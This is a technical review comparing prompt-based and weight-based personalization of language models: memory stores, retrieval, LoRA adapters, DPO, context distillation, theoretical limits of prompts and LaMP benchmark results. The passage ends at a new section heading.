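# Applying a User's Stated Preferences to a Language Model: Prompts versus Weight Updates

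## Two ways to apply what a user has said they want

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Apart from chance, its replies depend on its weights, which are the billions of numbers set by training, and on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives with a request. The prompt includes the user's question and usually begins with a system message containing instructions from the company behind the application. Software may also add earlier turns of the conversation, documents, or notes about the user.

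Anyone who wants such a model to suit a particular person can therefore change its prompt or its weights. Prompt-level guidance adds the person's preferences to the prompt as text and leaves the weights unchanged. A weight update changes the model's parameters, or adds new ones, so that the prompt doesn't need to include the preferences. Deployed assistants typically rely on the prompt, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues observe in *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment in which 530 people compared personalized models. Researchers have also studied weight updates, mostly with simulated users.

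A hypothetical user, Ruth, is vegetarian, dislikes jazz and wants short answers. A developer could store these facts as a dozen words sent with her questions, or as a few million numbers that a server adds to the model whenever she logs in. Ruth might not notice any difference between the two on the first day.

### What elicitation yields

An elicited preference is something a user wants from the model, which the system has obtained by asking or from the user's remarks, choices, or past writing. It can take quite different forms, and the form affects what a developer can do with it.

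The PRISM dataset, on which Kirk and colleagues built their experiment, contains both written preferences and ratings. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, each wrote two to five sentences about how an AI system should behave. They then talked to language models and rated up to four replies to their opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants did not see. The sentences can go straight into a prompt, while the ratings are better suited to training because any two replies that a person scored differently form a pairwise choice.

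Other evidence of preferences is collected without asking users what they want. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) infers a user's preference from the corrections they make to a draft and applies it to later drafts. Past writing is less direct evidence, because it shows an author's habits, which may not reflect what the author wants. Researchers have collected Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and the titles of scholarly articles, grouped by author, to test whether a model can write the next one as that author would.

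An interview gives more detail about what a user wants than a slider does. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 question people, then placed the whole transcript in GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 either invented examples for the person to judge (would you read this article on fusion cuisine?), asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions, e.g., about hobbies and why they appeal. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph about what they wanted, and others labelled ready-made examples. The 388 participants had five minutes each and were spread over three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of characters make a valid email address. Each participant and the model then separately judged the same unseen cases, and the researchers scored the model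 by the probability it had assigned to the participant's answer.

In the conference version of the same paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) report that open-ended questions matched the self-written paragraph on the moral cases and beat it on articles and email addresses. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less so. The samples were small (20 to 30 people for each combination of method and subject), and all participants were English speakers from the United States. A more important limitation here is that GPT-4 received everything participants produced as text, with no weight update, so the experiment can show that asking helps but not which way of applying the answers is better. It also tested only how well GPT-4 predicted people's judgements, not how well it wrote replies for them.

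People do not always know their own rules. One participant in the email task said that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted "user@domain.edu". The developer can give the model the stated rule, which is mistaken, or the participant's judgements, which include the exception but no rule. Neither a prompt nor a weight update corrects this by itself.

### From a remark to a prompt

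Suppose Ruth is planning a party with an assistant and mentions that she is vegetarian and doesn't want jazz. A week later, she complains that an answer is too long. For these remarks to affect a conversation a month later, software must add them to that conversation as text, which usually takes several steps.

The first step is extraction, in which a separate call to a language model reads the conversation and writes short facts that make sense without the original context. The extraction prompt in *Memory-R2* (2026) instructs the model to act as a "Personal Information Organizer", record likes, dislikes, favourites and opinions, and label each fact with the number of the turn it came from so that later software can trace it. A similar prompt in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) includes the warning that "missing a fact means it's lost forever".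 This is true of some designs, such as the system in *Thinking Ahead* (2026), which keeps conversation logs only for extraction and never searches them when it answers. Ruth's remarks would become three notes: she is vegetarian, she dislikes jazz, and she wants short answers.

The notes then go into a store, which developers call the assistant's memory. The system described in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* shows a language model each new fact beside similar stored ones and has it choose between adding the fact, updating an old one and doing nothing. If Ruth starts to eat fish, the model should replace the vegetarian note, because adding a new one would leave two notes that contradict each other. Stores also need pruning. In *Thinking Ahead*, after fifty new facts have accumulated, a language model merges those that are close in both meaning and time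 into single statements, and the system keeps the original identifiers.

Some systems condense the material further, into a user profile. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o write a brief description of each participant from their demographic details, stated preferences and rated conversations. *POPI* (2025) has a model summarize the preferences behind a user's choices between replies. A profile is short enough to include with every request, but summarizing loses some of the information.

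When the store is too large to send whole, the system uses retrieval to select the notes most relevant to the current question. A common method converts the question and each note into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and picks the notes whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Older methods count shared words. When Ruth asks for dinner ideas, the vegetarian note should rank high and the jazz note low. But her preference for short answers isn't tied to any topic, so a similarity search is unlikely to retrieve it for a question about dinner or anything else. That kind of preference works better in a profile that the system always inserts.

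Developers can insert preference text in more than one place. Kirk and colleagues put the profile in the system message, while *POPI* puts its summary directly above the user's question. Placement matters when instructions conflict, because developers train models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions take priority. In one set-up tested in *MemUse* (2026), a first call to the model lists up to five details from earlier conversations that are relevant to the user's message, and a second call receives them under the heading "Notes from your prior conversations". If the first call finds nothing, the second receives a line to that effect.

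Finally, the model writes its reply using the same weights that serve every other user. The reply may not draw on the text in the prompt. In *MemUse*, between a fifth and just over a quarter of replies worked the earlier conversation in naturally when the model had the ordinary prompt. Telling the model in the prompt to look out for cues raised the share to between 31.5 and 41.1 percent. Each condition had 73 test cases.

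The model also has to process the added text again with every request. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, timed this on a seven-billion-parameter model. An answer took about 32 milliseconds without personalization, 45 with retrieved records, 67 with retrieved records and a profile, and 462 with the user's full history in the prompt.

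### From a history to an adapter

The other way starts by turning the same material into training examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a question with the reply that the user wrote or would have wanted. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives each token of that reply a higher probability. A developer could pair Ruth's questions about food with vegetarian recipes, and keep the replies to all her questions brief.

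Preference optimization works from choices instead. An example now has three parts: the question *x*, the reply *y₁* that the user preferred, and the reply *y₂* that the user passed over. The older procedure, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, first trains a separate reward model to score replies and then trains the language model to earn high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter way, DPO, which dispenses with the reward model and with reinforcement learning. For each example it minimizes

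loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply *y* after question *x*, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before training. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a positive constant that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, each measured against the starting model. If Ruth has repeatedly picked the shorter of two replies, training on her choices pushes the model towards brevity. It may also push the model towards anything else the shorter replies had in common, since the data include her choices but not her reasons.

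Giving every user a full copy of a retrained model would be absurdly expensive. The usual remedy is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A language model consists largely of weight matrices, rectangular tables of numbers by which it multiplies its internal signals. LoRA leaves each original matrix as it is and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + BA

*W₀* is the original matrix, which has *d* rows and *k* columns and which training does not change. *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, so their product *BA* has the same shape as *W₀*. *W* is the matrix the model then uses. The rank *r* is far smaller than *d* or *k*, so training adjusts far fewer numbers than *W₀* contains. In GPT-3, the largest model that Hu and colleagues adapted, *d* is 12,288. A square matrix of that size has about 151 million entries, whereas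 *B* and *A* with a rank of 4 have 98,304 between them. Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so the correction *BA* is zero at first and the model is initially unchanged.

The adapter consists of the trained matrices *A* and *B* for all the adapted layers, and the developer needs to store only these for each customized version. For GPT-3, this shrank the file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customized versions would take about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

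*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) applied this to individuals in a method called One PEFT Per User (OPPU), where PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Each user gets a private adapter, trained on their history and plugged into a shared base model. When Ruth sends a request, the server looks up her adapter and either adds *BA* to the weights in advance or computes the correction alongside them. Adding it in advance adds no time per answer, but makes it hard to batch Ruth's request with those of users who have other adapters. Computing it alongside the weights avoids that problem but is somewhat slower.

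Training still takes time for each person, and the developer has to repeat it as the history grows. A hypernetwork removes this step. It is a second network that takes a description of the user and outputs the adapter's weights in a single pass. In the version by Tan and colleagues, a language model first summarizes the user's history, and software adds the past records most relevant to the current question. An embedding model converts this text to a list of numbers, which the hypernetwork turns into an *A* and a *B* for each position in the base model. The researchers train the hypernetwork once, on many users. During training, it generates an adapter from a person's earlier history, and the researchers measure how well the adapted model predicts what that person did next and use the error to adjust the hypernetwork. After that, producing an adapter is 33 times faster than training one.

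In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues at Google (2026) applied the idea to mobile phones, which can run a small language model but generally lack the memory to train one. Their hypernetwork reads examples of the user's writing on the phone and produces the adapter there, after which the phone can reuse the hypernetwork's memory for other data. The hypernetwork learned better when training rewarded adapters that reproduced what a model with the user's examples in its prompt would have written. The researchers caution that a hypernetwork draws on what it has learned from other people, so a user who resembles none of them would probably need an adapter trained in the ordinary way.

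For Ruth, then, a hypernetwork resembles prompting only in its input, which could be the same profile that another system would paste into the prompt. The model receives a set of numbers, and neither she nor the developer can tell from them that she dislikes jazz.

### Teaching a model to read preferences, or storing them in it

The word "fine-tuning" covers both shared training and training a per-user adapter. Both change weights, but only the per-user adapter replaces the profile in Ruth's prompt. Shared training produces one model for everybody and trains it to follow whatever preferences appear in its prompt. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024), for example, pairs the same instruction with many different system messages in its training data, so that the model learns to adapt its reply to the message. Such a model may follow Ruth's profile more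 closely than an ordinary one, but its weights contain nothing about her, and without the profile it may well suggest chicken. A per-user adapter stores her preferences in its weights, so if training has succeeded, the recipes stay vegetarian with no profile in the prompt.

In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) also distinguish user-specific parameters from a single steerable model. They note that the steerable model depends on users' stated preferences or descriptions, which standard preference-training datasets do not contain.

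LoRA can serve either purpose, which makes the terms easy to confuse. Augenstein and colleagues trained one shared LoRA adapter on prompts that included examples from each user, so that the model learned to imitate whoever appeared in its prompt. They compared it with private LoRA adapters of the same rank, some trained and some generated by the hypernetwork. Training can also help a model learn what a user wants before it applies those preferences. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a model to ask users better questions about what they want, without storing anyone's preferences in the weights. After two rounds of training, judges preferred its eventual replies to the original model's on 72 percent of tasks.

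This distinction affects how to interpret much of the evidence. A report that fine-tuning beats prompting may mean that a private adapter did better than a profile, which favours storing preferences in weights. It may also mean that a model trained to read profiles did better than one that wasn't. That result, if anything, favours prompts, since the information about the user still came from the profile.

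An adapter trained for a single user seems to use much of its capacity on things that many users have in common. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) trained separate adapters for many users, looked for directions of change that recurred in one group, and measured how much of the change in other users' adapters lay along them. Thirty-two directions, 0.8 percent of those available, covered between 54 and 68 percent of the change, while 32 random directions covered 0.78 percent. These figures measure the size of the change in the weights, not its effect on replies. Each user's adapter had 4.19 million parameters in the set-up they tested. Their own method learns the common part once and trains eight numbers for each user.

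A private adapter may therefore beat a model that hasn't been fine-tuned partly because it has learned the task, which would help any user. The fair comparison is with a model fine-tuned on everyone's data together, and Kirk and colleagues included one. Their personalized model was a hybrid. It learned a series of vectors for each participant, ten tokens long, which the system placed before the prompt, and it updated the shared weights at the same time. The vectors go where text would go, but they are learned parameters that no one can read or edit as words, so they belong with the weight updates.

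In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) considers prompts and training complementary. Gârbacea argues that prompts have limited room, which forces systems to summarize, and that they steer surface behaviour more easily than the reasoning beneath it, while training goes deeper and spreads its cost over many requests. The paper therefore recommends prompts for the immediate context and training for stable, long-term preferences. This division is sensible, but the paper does not test it. It also assumes that a developer can tell in advance which preferences are stable, and even one that looks stable, such as vegetarianism, may not hold.

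Anyone choosing between the two paths, or combining them, has to answer five questions. How faithfully do the replies respect a preference, including when Ruth asks about a weekend away and does not mention food? How long does the effect last, over a long conversation and over months, and what happens to it when the company replaces the base model her adapter was trained for? How much control does she have? For example, can she see what the system stores about her and change it by correcting a line of text, or must someone produce new weights? What happens when she and the developer disagree, e.g., when a cooking service has told its assistant to write long, detailed recipes and she wants three lines? And how hard is it for an outsider to make the system act on a preference she never had, by planting a false note in its memory of her or a doctored example in her training data?

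## What theory says prompts and weight updates can each do

Most of the mathematics on this subject concerns faithfulness, the first of those five questions. Researchers treat the model as a probability distribution over replies, define the distribution that would suit Ruth, and ask how close a prompt or a weight update can bring the model to it.

### One target for both methods

Let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the base model gives reply *y* to question *x*, and let r(x,y), the reward, measure how much Ruth would like that reply. Training for reward alone works badly. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the best policy would then put all its probability on the top-scoring reply and lose the variety of the original model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, and look for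 the distribution *p* that maximizes

average of r(x,y) under p − β KL(p‖p₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log [p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)] over replies drawn from *p*. It is zero when *p* and *p*₀ are identical and grows as they differ more. The constant β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given divergence from *p*₀.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each reply's probability must satisfy

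r(x,y) − β (log [p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)] + 1) + c = 0

where *c* is the same for every reply and keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Rearranging gives

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a scaling factor. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a shorter proof that this solution is the only one. The objective equals β log Z minus β times the divergence between *p* and the solution, so it is highest when the two coincide. The DPO loss comes from the same formula: taking logarithms for two replies and subtracting makes Z cancel, and leaves the expression inside σ as the reward gap between them.

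Now suppose that the developer leaves the weights alone and adds a sentence *z*, "I dislike jazz", to the prompt. If the model treats the sentence as evidence in the way that probability theory prescribes, Bayes' rule gives the new odds between two replies:

p₀(y₁|x,z) / p₀(y₂|x,z) = [p₀(y₁|x) / p₀(y₂|x)] × [p₀(z|x,y₁) / p₀(z|x,y₂)]

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the sentence is in a conversation that ends with *y₁* than in one that ends with *y₂*. Training multiplies the same starting odds by exp([r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]/β). The two methods therefore agree when the logarithm of the likelihood ratio equals the reward gap divided by β.

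Suppose Ruth asks where to hold her party, and the base model suggests a jazz club 80 percent of the time and a bowling alley 20 percent. The odds of it suggesting the bowling alley are 1 to 4. If the bowling alley's reward is higher by 3 and β = 1, training multiplies those odds by e³, or about 20. The odds become 5 to 1, and the bowling alley's share rises to 83 percent. A sentence in the prompt stating her preference has the same effect if its likelihood ratio is 20 in favour of the bowling alley. Doubling β to 2 reduces the training factor to about 4.5 and the share to 53 percent.

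The results of both methods also depend on the base model's initial probabilities. If the bowling alley had started at 1 percent, the factor of 20 would have raised it only to 17 percent, and neither formula can raise a reply's probability if it starts at zero.

Korbak and colleagues also interpret the training formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. In their view, this separates choosing the target distribution from approximating it, two tasks that developers tend to conflate. A developer can fail at either. For example, one of Li and colleagues' participants gave a rule about email addresses that was a bad target, and applying it more skillfully would not have helped.

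However, the methods have to agree on every question, not just the one about the venue. "I dislike jazz" has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for two possible answers about income tax, so Bayes' rule leaves their odds almost unchanged. But a reward inferred from a few of Ruth's choices might differ between those answers by accident, and adapters do sometimes change replies on unrelated subjects.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

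Since the two methods can share a target, a developer can try to convert a prompt into a weight update. Context distillation trains the model to write, without the prompt, what it would have written with it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced the method, partly because a prompt uses up space and computing time. The prompted model serves as the teacher and the unprompted model as the student, and training minimizes

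average over training texts x of KL( p₀(·|x,z) ‖ p_θ(·|x) )

where θ stands for the student's weights and the dot for all possible continuations. In the party example, training would continue until the student gave the bowling alley 83 percent with no mention of jazz in its prompt.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would instead make the model more likely to produce text that resembles the prompt. Ruth's assistant might start to write that it is a vegetarian who dislikes jazz, and still recommend the club.

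In the original version, the student learns from existing text, and in some others it learns from the teacher's replies. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains the weakness of learning from the teacher's replies. When the student later writes its own reply, it has to continue from partial text that the teacher would rarely have produced and that the student was not trained on. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had the student write the replies and used the prompted teacher to correct the student's probabilities token by token. On mathematics, text-based games and specialist tasks, this beat the baseline methods and did less damage to abilities outside the training material.

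*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) connects this procedure to the reward formula. It derives that matching a teacher is the same as training with a KL penalty and a reward equal to the teacher's log-probability minus a reference model's. If the reference is the unprompted model, the reward for each token is how much the prompt raises that token's log-probability. A developer could also give this reward more weight than the penalty. Doubling the reward's weight would apply the factor of 20 twice and bring the bowling alley to 99 percent.

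The loss in context distillation is an average over a chosen set of texts. If it falls to zero, the student matches the teacher on every question that could have come up in training. The loss doesn't constrain answers to other questions, so different weights can fit the training questions equally well but answer the others differently. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the developer chooses the training questions explicitly by specifying a distribution of raw inputs before training starts.

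In practice the match is even looser. For its version, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) took half of the text from pretraining data and half from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. It stored the teacher's probabilities only for the 50 most likely tokens at each position and lumped the rest together.

If all of Ruth's training questions were about recipes and venues, the student might still handle a question about a weekend away correctly, but there is no mathematical guarantee that it would. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would also copy the teacher's mistakes. If the prompted model failed to account for her being vegetarian whenever the subject was travel, the distilled model would too.

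### Limits on what a prompt can reach

So far the argument has assumed that some prompt can take the model to the target. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, tested that assumption by tracing what a prefix does inside an attention layer, the part of the model that combines information from different positions in the text. For each position, an attention head distributes weights that add up to 1 over the positions it can see. Its output is the weighted average of vectors computed from them. An extra item at the front takes a share *a* of the weight and shrinks all the other weights by the same factor, so the output changes from *t* to

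t′ = a v + (1 − a) t

where the vector *v* depends only on the prefix. If a head divided its attention 60, 30 and 10 percent among three words of Ruth's question, and the prefix took half, the words would get 30, 15 and 5 percent. Their proportions stay the same. Fine-tuning can change the matrices that produce the weights, and with them the proportions.

Petrov and colleagues then trained tiny transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to see whether this matters. One had learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91 percent accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy, while a learned prefix of one vector scored zero. Another model was trained on four tasks without being told which to perform, and a prefix could make it perform any one of them with at least 90 percent accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix reached 93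 percent accuracy on a new combination of two familiar tasks, but only 1 percent on a counting task that needed a different skill. A LoRA adapter reached 92 percent on the counting task, while a 12-vector prefix with the same number of parameters scored zero.

The result about attention holds exactly only where the prefix has not already altered the layer's inputs, which in practice means the first layer. Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix can change attention in the next layer, though less freely than fine-tuning can. The result also applies only when the guidance comes before the content, as it does in the profiles of Kirk and colleagues and of *POPI*, and not when it comes after the question. In later experiments in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), learned prefixes changed the attention patterns of real language models considerably but still performed badly, so fixed attention is probably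 not the main reason for their weakness.

The limit hardly matters for most preferences. A large model can already write vegetarian recipes and short answers, so Ruth's profile only has to select those skills. Prefixes did this well even in the tiny models.

About four months later, the same three researchers reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function on a high-dimensional sphere to any accuracy. Each prefix vector works like an entry in a lookup table, with one part marking a location on the sphere and another holding the desired output there. The head averages these outputs, giving most weight to the entries nearest the input. To extend the result to sequences of length *T*, they needed *T* + 2 attention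 layers.

The two papers are compatible because they make claims about different models. The 2023 paper identifies changes that no prefix can make to a given trained model. The 2024 paper shows that a suitable model exists by constructing its weights by hand, and describes these weights as unlikely to arise from training on real data.

The table may also have to be extremely long. In the smallest case the theorem covers, a sphere of dimension 8, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on prefix length by 2³⁷⁸, a number with 114 digits. The same change multiplies the usual estimate for a trained network by 256. Petrov and colleagues note that their bound may be far from the best possible.

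*Ask, and it shall be given* also proves that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove a universal approximation result for a one-layer attention network with random weights, so the weights don't have to be built by hand. But their prompts are soft, which means they are made of freely chosen vectors instead of words, like the prompts Kirk and colleagues learned for each participant. Theorems about soft prompts therefore give little support for using a written profile.

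*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly negative results for prompts made of ordinary tokens. Deciding whether a prompt of reasonable length can bring a given model to a given accuracy on a set of questions is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. For some sets of questions, any model with fixed weights has at least one set of answers that no prompt can make it give. Prompts much shorter than the task rarely make a model succeed if it fails without them, and much longer ones can make it give the same answer to different questions. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the task avoid both problems.

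These theorems concern arbitrary pairings of questions with answers, which a prompt has to encode roughly as a list. Ruth's wishes are much more regular, so three words ("I dislike jazz") cover thousands of questions. She also supplies the words herself, so nobody has to search for them. The results matter more to a developer who wants software to find the best profile by trial and error. Yu and colleagues show that a prompt fitted to examples carries over to new questions only if there are more examples than tokens in the prompt, roughly speaking. By that measure, a 200-token profile tuned on 30 of Ruth's past choices could easily fit them by luck.

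In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found a different limit by treating the model as an ideal Bayesian predictor. A network trained to predict sequences from many sources approaches such a predictor if it is flexible enough and its training converges. For this predictor, a prompt is evidence about which source is generating the sequence, and more evidence generally narrows the possibilities to one.

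In one study, researchers trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, with every bias equally likely, then tried to adapt them to new tasks. In theory, a prompt can prepare such a network for a single coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time. With only six tokens, the best sequence of flips fell short of the optimum, but a soft prompt of the same length reached it. When the new task was a coin whose chance of heads was equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent, no prompt succeeded, not even a soft prompt of 25 vectors, but full fine-tuning and LoRA both did.

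An account that Ruth shares with a partner who wants long answers has the same structure, because the assistant should expect one style or the other, not something in between. Unlike a string of coin flips, though, a sentence can describe such a situation outright. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as new to a model trained on much of the internet. They also mention two drawbacks of weight tuning. It changes the network permanently unless the developer keeps the old weights, and what a model learns through its weights sometimes generalizes worse than what it learns from its prompt.

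### A prompt as a temporary weight update

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, questioned how deep the difference between the two methods goes. In each block of a transformer, a feed-forward network follows the attention layer, and its first step is to multiply the attention output by a matrix *W*. Let *a* be the attention output at some position without Ruth's note in the prompt, and *a′* the output with it. The block computes the same result if the developer removes the note and adds to *W* the correction

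ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here *aᵀ* is *a* written as a row, and ‖a‖² is its squared length. Multiplying ΔW by *a* gives W(a′ − a), which is exactly what the missing note would have contributed. The correction is a column multiplied by a row, so it has the form of a rank-1 LoRA update *BA*.

The proof needs few assumptions, but the vector *a* must not be zero. Blocks with the usual shortcut connections also need a change to a bias vector. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the design of Gemma, Google's family of open models. When Dherin and colleagues checked the formula on a ten-layer transformer, the two computations' outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

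The formula holds for random weights as well as trained ones, and even for a note that has no effect on the attention output, where ΔW is zero. So the fact that it holds isn't evidence that the model has learned anything from the note. On small regression problems, however, Dherin and colleagues found that the implied corrections pointed in much the same direction as actual fine-tuning steps.

The correction depends on *a*, and so on the token the model is processing. Each token needs its own correction, which suggests that no single fixed update can exactly reproduce a prompt's effect in a general transformer. A per-user adapter is a fixed update, so it can only approximate that effect. Using a one-layer model, Dherin and colleagues computed the best fixed correction for sets of 1 to 100 sample queries. With few samples, the correction fitted those queries but did worse on 100 others, and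 the difference narrowed as the number of samples increased. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) uses the same least-squares approach to build a reusable patch from a prompt. As in context distillation, how well the patch works depends on the questions used to make it.

### What the mathematics leaves open

Bayes' rule gives the factor by which a note should shift the odds, but it can't show that a real model shifts them by that much, or at all. In *MemUse*, most replies made no natural use of the earlier conversation. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) argues that a model can teach itself from a demonstration, but the argument depends on its stated In-Context Assumption, that a model with the demonstration in its prompt already comes close to the reward-tilted optimum.

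*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares a language model with an ideal Bayesian assistant, whose answers can be calculated exactly. In each of several rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The comparison covers the flight recommended, the probabilities given to all three flights, and the beliefs about what the user wants. Checking each separately is useful because a model could pick the right flight from mistaken beliefs, then go wrong when offered different flights.

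Theory gives equally little guidance on how well training works with a few examples per user. In the choice model behind DPO, a reward gap of 3 means that Ruth would pick the bowling alley over the jazz club about 95 times in 100. The chance that she would reject jazz ten times in a row is then 62 percent, and with a gap of 10 it is almost certain that she would. Ten choices are therefore too few to distinguish a clear preference from an absolute one, yet if they are unanimous, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. At a gap of 10 and β = 1, the model almost never suggests the jazz club.

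In the formula, β determines how far the model moves. In this case, β affects how fast it moves but sets no stopping point, so the result depends on when the developer ends training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly reports that in reinforcement learning, adding an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. The order of the evidence can also matter. Under Bayes' rule, a remark from March and one from June count equally if they bear equally on a fixed preference, but some parametric memories that update step by step lose the earlier remark.

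## Benchmark comparisons using people's past writing and ratings

Researchers have also compared the two methods experimentally, mostly using people's past writing and ratings. Such records are plentiful, and what the person actually did serves as the right answer. Most of these studies use LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a benchmark that gives the model a question and earlier work by the person whose answer it has to match. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, used all seven LaMP tasks, and the record sizes below come from their version of the benchmark.

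| Task | What the model must produce | What the user's record contains | Average records per user | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation identification | Which of two papers the user cited | The user's own papers | 84 | Accuracy |
| Movie tagging | One of 15 tags for a film | Film descriptions with the user's tags | 87 | Accuracy, F1 |
| Product rating | The score, 1 to 5, that goes with a review | Earlier reviews and scores | 185 | Mean absolute error, root mean squared error |
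| News headlines | The author's headline for an article | Earlier articles and headlines | 205 | ROUGE |
| Scholarly titles | The author's title for an abstract | Earlier abstracts and titles | 88 | ROUGE |
| Email subjects | The sender's subject line | Earlier emails and subject lines | 56 | ROUGE |
| Tweet paraphrasing | A rewording in the user's style | Earlier tweets | 16 | ROUGE |

Accuracy is the share of right answers, and F1 accounts for both tags the model applied wrongly and tags it missed. Mean absolute error is the average distance from the user's score, while root mean squared error gives large misses more weight. ROUGE measures how much the model's text overlaps with the user's, either in single words (ROUGE-1) or in the longest series of words that both contain in the same order (ROUGE-L). Other researchers usually leave out the email task because its data are private, and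 several add a task of sorting a journalist's articles into categories.

None of these LaMP tasks includes a stated preference. If Ruth writes vague subject lines and would like help with them, LaMP still rewards the model for writing vague ones. The rating task reveals even less about what someone wants, because the model only has to guess the score from a finished review, and it can usually tell a furious review from a delighted one without knowing anything about the reviewer. LaMP therefore tests how well a system imitates past behaviour, which matters for drafting in someone's voice but is weak evidence about whether an assistant would follow a stated preference such as "no jazz".

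### Retrieval far ahead of adapters

Salemi and Zamani started from FlanT5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model. In the retrieval condition, they added four of the user's records to the prompt. In the adapter condition, they trained LoRA adapters on each test user's records alone, making 50 passes through them. They tried four ranks, from 8 to 64, training 37,560 adapters in total. A third condition combined an adapter with retrieved records.

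On average, retrieval improved on the unpersonalized model by 14.92 percent, adapters by 1.07 percent, and the combination by 15.98 percent. The gap between retrieval and adapters was widest in citation identification, where accuracy was 0.502 without personalization (about chance), 0.506 with the best adapters, 0.672 with retrieval, and 0.671 with both. For email subjects, ROUGE-1 was 0.335 without personalization, 0.343 with adapters, 0.433 with retrieval, and 0.437 with both.

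The adapters' failure at the citation task is weak evidence that weights cannot store a preference. The records contain people's papers but no examples of choosing between citations, so Salemi and Zamani trained the adapters on a different task, writing an abstract from a title. Retrieval, by contrast, put the titles of the person's papers directly into the question.

The retrieval average also depends on a component that chose the best search method for each question. With only BM25, a standard word-matching method, the gain averages about 8 percent across the same scores, which is still well above the figure for adapters. The gain disappears on scholarly titles and tweets.

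Salemi and Zamani then checked whether the amount of data per person mattered. Adapters tended to help people with longer records in five of the seven tasks and overall, while retrieval tended to help people with shorter ones. They suggest that most users have too little data to train an adapter, and that the right records are harder to retrieve from a large collection. Their analysis coded each person only as better or worse off and dropped anyone whose score did not change, so it doesn't measure how much each method helped.

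Scholarly titles were an exception. In 17 of the 18 cases where adapters lowered the score, the user was not the main author of most of the papers in their record. Senior researchers are listed as authors on many papers that others wrote, so an adapter trained on these papers learns their co-authors' habits.

Adapters improved results most on the email task. Salemi and Zamani suspect this is because FlanT5 had never seen these private messages, whereas it had probably seen much of the other data in training. But retrieval improved results far more than adapters did on the same task, so unfamiliar data does not by itself favour weight updates.

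### Adapters on a model that knows the task

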